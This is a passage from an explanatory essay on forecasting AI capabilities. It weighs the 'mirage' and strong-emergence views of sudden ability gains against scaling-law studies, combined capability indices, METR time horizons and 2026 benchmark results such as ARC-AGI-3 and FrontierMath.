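OpenAI's forecasts strongly support the mirage view's claim about foreseeability, because OpenAI made them in advance and they spanned a thousandfold increase in compute. But the fit used only problems that every model in it had solved at least once in many attempts, so it leaves out the problems on which small models had no measurable success, where the views disagree most. OpenAI also predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, while the headline score is the average pass rate itself. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time, its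 average pass rate is 45.5%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back to a rate gives 9.5%.

OpenAI also gives an example of a trend that would have misled forecasters. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model reads about a bet and has to judge whether taking it was a good decision given the odds, even if the bettor was unlucky. Earlier models got worse at this as they grew, so anyone extending the trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did better.

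#### Why wrong answers spoil the forecast

Multiple-choice questions look simpler than programming, but their scores can be harder to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the point at which predictability disappears. They studied five model families on twelve benchmarks and followed each score through the steps that produce it:

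log-probability of the right answer → its probability → its share among the listed options → right or wrong

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, including many that aren't among the answer options. The tester therefore keeps only the options' probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The option with the highest probability counts as the model's answer.

For each question, the researchers measured how strongly the score at each step correlated with training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions at the start of the chain. After the rescaling, that was true of only 40%, and the final step from shares to accuracy weakened the correlation further.

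Prediction is difficult because whether a model gets a question right also depends on how it divides probability among the wrong options. A model that gives 0.4 to the right option and 0.2 to each of three wrong ones gets the question right, but if it gives 0.4 to the right option and 0.6 to a single wrong one, it gets the question wrong. The table shows this for an invented question with four options, where A is correct.

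| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A (correct) | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Probability of B | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Probability of C | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Probability of D | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Loss on the correct answer | 3.22 | 2.30 | 1.61 |
| A's share of the four options | 40% | 25% | 50% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
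| Result | Right | Wrong | Right |

The loss on the correct answer falls steadily, but the medium model has learned something, perhaps a common misconception, that raises the probability it assigns to B. Its answer is wrong, and its Brier score is twice as bad as the small model's.

Testing more questions doesn't average this problem out. A shift of probability between two wrong options matters only if one of them was close in probability to the right answer, so the effects don't cancel. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, so it might be possible to forecast each option on each question separately. But for any given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude, and the researchers leave open whether such forecasts would work.

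Scoring may well create a jump while the underlying quantity improves smoothly, but the result shows that a forecaster may still be unable to predict the score from that quantity. The mirage view usually combines the claim that scoring creates jumps with the claim that they can be predicted. Three of the 2024 paper's co-authors also wrote the original mirage paper, which recommended continuous scores for forecasting. The 2024 paper reports that the Brier score, though continuous, does little to restore predictability.

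Predicting which of two models will be better is easier than predicting how well either will do. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), the DataDecide project used small models to compare 25 collections of training text. Scores based on the probability of the right answer made results on MMLU, HumanEval and several other tests over 80% predictable with 0.01% of the target compute. Developers can use such comparisons to choose training data, but the comparisons don't show what a model trained on that data will be able to do.

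#### How many tests behave well?

Successful forecasts on a few tests don't show how common such tests are. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had used to relate scores to loss. They checked which tasks followed a simple curve:

score = a × exp(cx) + b

Here x is the loss on held-out text, and a, b and c are constants. Only 18 tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, scores changed direction, fluctuated, showed no trend, jumped, or fell as models improved.

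The choice of held-out text mattered too. The researchers compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models improved sooner when loss was measured on web text, but the C4 models improved sooner when it was measured on computer code. Results also varied between laboratories. Of the ten tasks that two teams had both run, three showed clearly different trends, though in one case the trend was missing only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses.

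These results count against any general claim that downstream scores are predictable, including a broad reading of the clean power laws that Krajewski and colleagues found at Apple. However, 39% is the share of tasks that fit one kind of curve, not the share that someone could have forecast. Lourie and colleagues count tasks with a steep S-shaped rise as irregular, and a forecaster with a better formula might have predicted some of those rises.

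Forecasters often leave out irregular tasks. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) forecasts a combined score for 22 tasks from 17 of them. For each of the 17, it predicts the loss on the right answer from compute, and then accuracy from that loss. It averages the predicted accuracies and multiplies by a constant, about 0.87 in one comparison, to estimate the full score. This may work well for the average, but it would miss a sudden gain on any of the five omitted tasks.

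Forecasters can also train a neural network to continue the curve instead of fitting a formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports an average error of 1.99% on 66 tasks, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped curves. The network uses the accuracy a model has already reached during training, so it forecasts the rest of a run that has started. A small average error can also hide large misses. A forecaster who is off by 1 point on 60 tasks and by 12 points on the other six has an average error of only 2 points, but those six may be the tasks where accuracy jumped.

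#### Better small experiments

Some unpredictability may come from badly tuned small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted loss curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the curves on a model with 268 million. Before training a model, developers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model. The researchers couldn't fit a usable curve when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but they got an accurate one when they tried 256.

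Small models are more sensitive to these choices. About 8% of the combinations came close to the best possible loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. A large model can therefore beat the trend only because the small models behind the forecast were poorly tuned. That surprise would also come from measurement, but finer scoring wouldn't remove it.

Even with good tuning, long-range forecasts can still be unreliable. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times to different samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, mainly because the estimates of the floor differed. Suppose two fitted curves both give a loss of 3.0 for the smallest model and 2.6 for one with ten times the compute, but one has a floor of 1.0 and the other 1.5. They predict losses of 2.28 and 2.31 at a hundred times the smallest model's compute, and 1.82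 and 1.93 at ten thousand times. A difference of 0.11 in the loss could easily affect whether the next model crosses a threshold.

*Pixel is All You Need* (2026) gives a more direct test of the mirage view's advice to measure single steps. Its models reason by generating a series of images, and the researchers measured the error in generating each next frame. They fitted a power law to models with 7.6 to 130 million parameters and used it to predict the error of a model with 458 million. The actual error was 2% below the prediction on text tasks and 8% above it on a task that involved tracing curves. If a model were predicted to fail on 4% of steps, a failure rate 8% higher than predicted, or about 4.3%, would lower its success rate on a 20-step task from about 44% to 41%. That is accurate enough to be useful, but the predicted model was only 3.5 times the size of the largest model used in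 the fit.

#### Forecasts for reinforcement learning

Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which pretraining curves do little to predict. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) notes that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for this stage of o3 as for o1. The researchers fitted curves to the early part of a training run, and the curves, when extrapolated, closely matched its final performance. But different methods had different performance ceilings, and a method that led with a small amount of compute could fall behind with a large amount.

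A ceiling is hard to estimate before performance gets near it. Suppose a model scores 30%, then 40%, then 50% as its compute doubles twice. A straight line and an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 80% both fit these scores perfectly.

| Further doublings of compute | Straight line | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 59% |
| 2 | 70% | 66% |
| 3 | 80% | 71% |
| 4 | 90% | 74% |

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted these two shapes to the first 200 steps of real training runs, then continued the runs to step 350, for a total of nearly twice the compute used in the first 200. A model trained on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off. As in pretraining, results on individual benchmarks were less stable than their average.

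*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) points to a deeper difficulty in reinforcement learning, where a model's behaviour determines what it learns from next, so the training data keep changing. In the game Craftax, predictions from small runs were accurate, but no single straight line described the best use of compute throughout training.

These results suggest that gains from reinforcement learning are fairly smooth within a run, which is consistent with the mirage view. But a new method starts a new curve with its own ceiling, so users could see a jump from one release to the next even if performance rose smoothly throughout both training runs. A forecaster who had only the old curve wouldn't have predicted the jump.

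### When a named ability will appear

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, tried to predict the rise of particular abilities without training any models. They collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks. Three combinations of those scores explained about 97% of the differences between models. The first, which is close to an overall average, explained nearly 80% on its own.

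They then related these three capability scores, written together as S, to performance on a new task:

log-odds of success ≈ β·S + α

The constants α and β are specific to the task, and β weights each of the three scores. Within a model family, S rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Some families get more capability from the same compute, so compute alone is a poor predictor when a forecaster combines models from different developers.

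Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to weaker models and tested it on stronger ones. By default, they fitted it to 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and kept 30 for the test. They examined four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Performance followed a steep but smooth curve, and results from the weaker models were often enough to predict where it would rise. They also registered their formulas in May 2024, and the forecasts held up well when they checked them that September on 20 newer models, including a Llama with 405 billion parameters.

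This favours the mirage view of those four tasks, since a rise that looked abrupt with five models became smooth with dozens. But the method needs a new model's benchmark scores to place it on the curve, so the model must already exist. Forecasting before training would mean first predicting those scores from compute, which adds another source of error. The weaker models also weren't all at chance. On the two arithmetic tasks, so many were close to perfect that the researchers had to lower the compute limit to a quarter of its original value to make the test difficult.

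Ruan and colleagues also used GPT-4's ordinary benchmark scores to predict how well it would work as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps. That is encouraging for a complex ability, but the test set contained only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one agent benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites a more general reason for caution when comparing public models. Earlier researchers found that training models on the tasks in a test can make their scores look more predictable than they otherwise would.

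#### Moving the threshold by fine-tuning

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried the harder task of forecasting from models that still scored at chance. They found that fine-tuning on a task lets weaker models acquire the ability, and that with more examples, even weaker models acquire it. They therefore fine-tuned models on smaller and smaller sets of examples, tracked how capable a model had to be to acquire the ability, and extended the trend to the few examples in an ordinary prompt.

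They described each performance curve as a flat stretch followed by a straight rise:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the pretraining loss, B is the score at chance and A sets the slope of the rise. E is the loss at which the rise begins, like the threshold η in the work of Du and colleagues. It depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k(log D)^α + c

Suppose α is 1, and the rise begins at a loss of 2.11 with 4,000 examples and 2.01 with 500. Extending the line to a prompt with five examples puts the threshold at about 1.79. A forecaster can calculate this threshold even if every available model has a higher loss.

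Snell and colleagues fitted the law to partly trained copies of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and checked its predictions against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. On all four tests, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. They then removed the most capable copies to see how early they could forecast successfully.

| Test | Lead in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
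| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

The maths result is slightly less reliable than the others. One forecast failed between two that succeeded, and three of the small copies turned out to be just past the threshold, although they still scored under 3%.

The team also made a forecast that nobody has been able to check. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 solved only 0.16% of APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. They predicted that the ability to solve them would probably appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, if Meta kept scaling on the same data. The predicted loss threshold was only 0.15 below the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model. At that scale, an error of 0.1, which counted as a success in the earlier tests, would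 greatly change the predicted model size.

These results fit a middle-ground view best. On MMLU and CommonsenseQA, the flat stretch remained when Snell and colleagues measured the probability of the right answer, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain it. Yet they could predict where it would end, which should be impossible if the strong-emergence view is right. A defender of that view could reply that a fourfold lead in compute is short, and Snell and colleagues contrast it with the thousandfold lead in OpenAI's forecasts of pass rates. If the next flagship uses ten times the compute of the last, a threshold beyond four times the last model's compute would be too far ahead to predict this way.

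The method also needs training examples, often several hundred. These would be hard to write for an ability that combines many skills, like managing a long research project, and Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may work less well for such tasks.

#### A warning from inside the network

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) uses a precursor to predict when an ability will appear during a single training run. The ability is copying repeated sequences, which depends on induction heads, and the precursor is a simpler attention head that attends to the previous token. Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, differing only in random seed. The models acquired the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400. In every run, the precursor's strength crossed a fixed alarm level before the ability appeared.

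The alarms came in almost the same order as the abilities, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 would be a perfect match. The median warning was 975 steps, or about 15% of the run. A high correlation alone doesn't make a forecast useful. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs just as well, but its median warning was only 50 steps, so it mostly detected the jump as it happened.

Howe also trained 15 models that couldn't gain the ability, some because their training text had no repetition and others because they had only one layer. None of them set off the alarm. In further tests, the ability appeared within the predicted 300-step interval in all ten runs with a different model width and in nine of ten runs with a new language.

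Howe then tried to make the rule fail by using a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for its own sake. The rule gave a false alarm in all ten models that could never gain the ability. Requiring an early sign in the model's behaviour as well removed these false alarms.

Halving the learning rate more than doubled the time between alarm and ability, so a fixed interval no longer worked. Howe replaced it with a proportional rule: the ability appears at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step number of the alarm. The rule held in all five runs of another new set-up, but is much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, the predicted range is 6,105 to 7,480, almost 80% as wide as the whole spread among the original 30 runs.

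The study is good evidence that an abrupt change can be predicted, which supports the claim that progress builds up inside a network first. But it has a single author, covers one ability in tiny models, and relies on a precursor that researchers already knew. Howe registered the predictions in a public code repository, without a third party. The precursor also came first in larger public models, but developers had released only one run per configuration, so those models couldn't be used to test whether the precursor predicts differences between runs.

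Howe says the method isn't ready for frontier models. Most of the worrying abilities have no known precursor, and a company that trains its largest model once has no failed runs from which to estimate how often the method gives false alarms. Even if the method worked, the warning would come partway through training. That would give a developer time to prepare tests, but it wouldn't help someone who has to plan before training starts.

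### An ability that nobody has named

All of these methods require knowing which capability to predict. Ruan and colleagues need scores on the task from existing models, Snell and colleagues need examples to train on, and Howe needs a known precursor.

An ability that nobody has named yet will probably improve along with existing benchmarks if it draws on the same skills. But the three capability scores that Ruan and colleagues found explain 97% of the differences in models' results on only eight tests. An ability that depends on something those tests don't measure could change sharply while the three scores barely change. Researchers also can't work out which new test to write from a general forecast that models will become more capable.

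Lourie and colleagues cite further evidence for the link Du and colleagues found between loss and ability. But that link helps forecasters only after someone discovers an unexpected ability in one model. They can then expect the same ability in other models trained on the same text to the same loss.

For this kind of forecast, the evidence still favours the strong-emergence view's conclusion that new abilities can't be foreseen, even if every ability turns out to improve smoothly. In 2023, OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before large training runs, and hoped this would become a common goal. In 2026, Pachocki still couldn't name the abilities he expected at the next levels of loss. Registered predictions can't cover an ability nobody has thought of, but they would let people count such surprises by checking which of a new model's important abilities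 were missing from the list.

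## Do the model releases of 2025 and 2026 fit a trend or show jumps?

Since 2025, measures that combine many tests have shown fairly steady progress, but scores on some single tests rose from almost zero to nearly full marks in little more than a year. This record covers the models that people want to forecast, but it is messier evidence than experiments on small models, where researchers know each model's size and how it was trained. Outsiders often know only a frontier model's release date and scores, and each developer changes several things at once.

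### Steady progress on combined measures

Since no single benchmark covers the whole period, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many in one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains the statistics behind a similar index for mathematics:

chance that a model answers a question correctly = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty is right half the time, and a model one unit better is right 73% of the time.

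Epoch AI set the scale of the ECI by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares ECI points to IQ points, because their size depends on modelling assumptions. A rise from 150 to 160 needn't be the same gain in ability as a rise from 130 to 140, so a straight line on this scale partly reflects how Epoch AI built the scale.

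Still, the line is very straight. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Thirteen models set records between then and June 2026, taking the index from 136.6 to 162.5 with a median step of about 2.2 points. Dividing the total gain by the median step, as the BIG-Bench researchers did to find breakthroughs, gives a ratio of 11.9, close to the 12 that twelve equal steps would give.

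But the estimates are too uncertain to rule out small jumps. The 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 159.0 to 164.9, which is wider than all but one of those twelve steps.

The line also closely predicted the score of a model that wasn't used to fit it. With data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI put the trend at 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that day, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it a score of 166. However, the interval is nearly nine points wide, which covers more than seven months of progress, so a score outside it was unlikely. For 19 November, the same line gives 168.3, with an interval of 164.7 to 174.4.

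#### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon measures progress by how long tasks take people. A 50% horizon of one hour means a model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR combined three sets of tasks, ranging from single steps of 1 to 30 seconds to research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

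METR put the 50% horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, 214 minutes for GPT-5 that August, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By these figures, the horizon doubled roughly every three months in both intervals, with no obvious jump. The comparison is approximate because METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered some recent values by up to a fifth.

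After that, the measure has too few tasks that are hard enough for the newest models. If a model completes nearly all the tasks, its results would be almost the same whether its true horizon was 20 hours or 60. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview and considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It also warned that its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol weren't robust. A sudden gain in the spring or summer of 2026 would therefore be very hard to detect with this measure.

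The ECI and the horizon agree well where both work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five ECI points. At 14 points a year, it would double every 4.3 months. But the two measures rely on similar kinds of task, and according to the forum post on capability scales, the faster progress both have shown since 2024 may come from a measurement flaw they share.

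#### What the averages hide

GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall, but its scores differ widely by subject. Lee gives it 170 in mathematics, a record, and 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. Its gains over earlier models are just as uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced. That gain is modest, though Astra takes about half the time per task. The same announcement claims near-perfect scores on two tests that the models of a year earlier could barely do.

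A combined index can stay smooth through leaps like these because of the slope a in the formula. Suppose a model's ability rises from half a unit below a question's difficulty to half a unit above it. With a slope of 1, its chance of success goes from 38% to 62%. With a slope of 10, it goes from 0.7% to 99.3%. Fitting the formula will tend to give a high slope to a test on which scores leap, so the models' ability scores barely move. Regular progress on the ECI is therefore weak evidence about whether single abilities appear suddenly, as is a smooth training loss.

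### Reasoning models bent the trend

Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to the earlier models and checking how well it predicted the following months. On three of four measures (the ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index), two lines did best, one for reasoning models, which developers train to write out their working, and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

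A forecaster who had extended the old line would have been wrong in two ways. If J is the size of the jump, b the old slope and b′ the new one, the miss after t years is

miss = J + (b′ − b)t

On 12 September 2024, Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and its line for non-reasoning models at about 132.6, so the jump, J, was 4.7 points. The reasoning line also rises about 7.8 points a year faster. A forecast that extended the non-reasoning line would therefore be about 12.5 points too low after a year, mostly because of the steeper slope. Reasoning models thus showed both a jump and a faster trend. Forecast errors can distinguish the two, because a jump alone causes a large error immediately that then stays the same size, while an underestimated slope causes a small error that grows with each release.

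Two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek provide unusually clear evidence that the cause was a change of method. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on the same pretrained base, 25 days later. Their ECI scores are 133.1 and 139.7, and the 90% intervals don't overlap. The gain equals about a year of progress at the old pace, and it didn't require a larger pretraining run. The scoring method can't easily explain the gain either, because the index scores both models the same way.

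#### Did the change start earlier?

The dates fit this account poorly. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, estimated that growth in the ECI sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a forum post, dates the change in that trend to February or March 2024, months before OpenAI released o1-preview. It adds that several models without built-in reasoning are on the faster trend.

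Part of the puzzle may come from fitting one bent line to data that contain a jump. Epoch's reasoning line, extended backwards, meets the non-reasoning line in early February 2024. A fit that allows a bend but no jump will therefore tend to put the bend months too early, even if nothing changed until September. This doesn't explain every non-reasoning model on the faster trend, and Epoch AI says the division between reasoning and non-reasoning models isn't clean. Developers also began using more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning around the same time.

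The acceleration may not be general. The three measures that show it focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily apply reinforcement learning. On WeirdML, a coding benchmark that allows five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line fitted the results best. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

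All three views can explain what happened, some more easily than others. Chain-of-thought had helped only large models, so defenders of strong emergence can point to a size threshold that came before the new method. But GPT-4 had already crossed that threshold, and this didn't indicate when the new method would arrive. On the mirage view, training made each step of a long solution more reliable, which would steeply raise scores on whole problems. That may be the right mechanism, but a forecaster who had measured the reliability of every step in GPT-4o would still have extrapolated from the wrong trend. The middle-ground view, that a new method brought its own curve, fits most naturally, but it didn't predict the timing either.

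### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive games whose rules and goals a model has to work out by playing. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, reported a best score of 0.50% in the months after the test's launch in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, at a cost of $26,000.

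On a graph of scores, this looks like a clear case of emergence. It looks different on a graph of log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where a steady gain in ability appears as a straight line instead of an S-shaped curve.

| Model | Released (2026) | Score | Log-odds | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 0.50% | −5.3 | 155.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.16% | −0.8 | 161.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 62.7% | 0.5 | 166 |

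By release date, the log-odds rose by about 0.8 a month between the first two models and 1.0 a month between the last two, which is close to steady. Against the ECI, they rose by about 0.67 per point and then 0.31, so the rise was steeper at first. Three models from two companies can't show which description is better. The first value is also sensitive to small errors in the score, and a true score of 0.25% would put it at −6.0.

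A test's scoring rule can make a rise like this steeper. Suppose a test divides the number of moves a person needs to finish a game by the number a model needs, and squares the result. A model that finishes in ten times as many moves as a person scores 1%, and one that finishes in twice as many scores 25%. Reporting the share of games finished separately from the number of moves would show how much of a rise came from efficiency.

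#### The harness

The harness is the software that connects a model to a test and determines what the model sees and can remember. ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. With a second harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory, Astra scored 99.9% on the same day.

The two scores differ by 37 points with no change in the model's weights. In log-odds, this gap is larger than the rise from February to September, although log-odds exaggerate differences near 100%. The harness can't be the only cause, because EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that the two runs also used different levels of reasoning effort. Still, the comparison shows that people can mistake better memory tools for a new ability, or miss an ability because the model lacks those tools.

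The standard harness removes most of this problem when comparing models, so 62.7% is the figure to compare with the earlier ones. But the comparison can't separate the effects of scale from those of method, because Astra, Opus 5 and Opus 4.6 differ in pretraining, post-training and maker. Developers could also have trained on similar games once ARC Prize had published the format.

Nobody could have worked out how steep the curve was from the 0.50% figure in March alone. A forecaster who also had earlier models' success rates, measured over thousands of attempts, might have been able to. Without those rates, the rise was a surprise whether it followed a trend or was a jump.

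### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of research-level mathematics problems. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score on its 50 problems was about 5%. OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra, which helps explain why the model's release seemed so dramatic to mathematicians.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43 problems, after finding errors across the wider collection. A correct solution fails if the reference answer is wrong, so the corrections could have raised scores without any gain in ability. But they can't plausibly explain most of the rise, because the 2025 models would have to have solved dozens of Tier 4 problems whose official answers were wrong. Rerunning those models on the corrected set would be a cheap way to measure how much the corrections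 raised scores.

All-or-nothing scoring on so few problems probably matters more, because it hides low success rates and because problems of similar difficulty can become solvable at about the same time. Lee's broader mathematics index also supports this explanation. Astra scores 170 on it, four points above its overall score, which is about three and a half months of progress at the current pace if the scales are comparable. That is a clear lead in mathematics, but far smaller than the change from 5% to 98%.

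Neither the mathematics index nor the ECI can prove that the underlying ability improved smoothly. Without graded attempts from the models in between, the two endpoints are consistent with gradual improvement, several separate jumps or one large jump.

### Cyber tasks and real research work

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete. It first estimated that this length doubled every eight months, then revised the estimate to 4.7 months. It later found that newer models exceeded the revised trend. Task length grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year at the first rate and 5.9 at the second. A forecast based on the first estimate would therefore have been about half the correct value after a year at the second rate, even if growth was smooth.

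The latest models could be above the trend line because the trend steepened again, because scores jumped once, or because scores scatter around any trend line. Distinguishing these explanations would take several more releases, since a steeper trend would widen the gap with each one.

Figures from inside OpenAI show much slower gains. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, tracks how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

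| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run models | 25% |

The figures for technical questions and environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* covers broader categories for August to October and reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

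OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, and the effect could be large. For example, if agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks, increasing monitoring from 10% to 40% of the work, with coding as the rest, raises the overall success rate from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. The change in tasks could also hide improvement if researchers give better agents harder jobs.

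Taken at face value, the gains are 0.15 to 0.18 in log-odds a month, about a fifth of the pace on ARC-AGI-3. A likely reason is that real work mixes easy and hard tasks, which agents master at different times. Scores on a benchmark with problems of similar difficulty rise steeply when models reach that level, whereas success rates on varied work rise gradually. This alone may explain some of the contrast between sudden jumps in benchmark scores and slow gains in usefulness.

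Use of the agents rose far faster than their success rate. Infobae reports that each researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day in October, 11 times as much as in May. Median spending grew by 62% in one month, to about $2,400 a day. The usefulness version of the middle-ground view would predict this pattern, which also resembles Willison's experience with coding agents. However, larger budgets or better tools for running many agents at once could also have caused the rise in use.

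### A step or a steeper trend at Anthropic

The newest evidence of a change in pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on internal Anthropic data that outsiders rarely see, including scores for unreleased models. According to a passage thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's own version of the ECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

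Before METR had those scores, there were too few public models to rule out that Anthropic had made one step up with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's own analysis, shows that the new slope was 1.86 times the old one with the break in the trend placed at Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times with it placed at Opus 4.6. thezvi thinks the unreleased models rule out the single step because they continue the faster climb.

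Anthropic doubled its pace while Epoch AI's line for the whole industry stayed straight. Naam suggests that much of the public acceleration was Anthropic catching up, and Epoch's scores support him. Claude Opus 4.5 was about four points below the industry trend in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5 was half a point above it in June 2026. A company can gain about 23 points a year for a while by closing a gap like that. But catching up can't explain unreleased models that may be well ahead of the public frontier, and the industry line doesn't include them.

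The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. METR attributes most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research, with considerable uncertainty. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. If METR is right, the pace of progress would depend on the same abilities that forecasters are trying to predict, and none of the three views addresses this difficulty directly.

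### The record of forecasters

METR's result was faster than well-informed people had expected. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial one. Anthropic's estimate six weeks earlier was at least 1.5 times. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. These look mostly like errors about the slope of the trend, because the forecasters expected improvement but underestimated how much there would be.

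*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, erred in the other direction on at least some measures. It described AI systems automating AI research and then rapidly surpassing people. Naam says the scenario overestimates the length of real tasks that AI can complete by a factor of more than 100. thezvi, however, considers METR's finding several months ahead of the scenario's timeline for research speed-up.

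Naam estimates AI models' 80% horizon, the length of task they complete with an 80% success rate. On the companies' own work, he puts it at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. On METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was four hours. Naam also says that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend implied.

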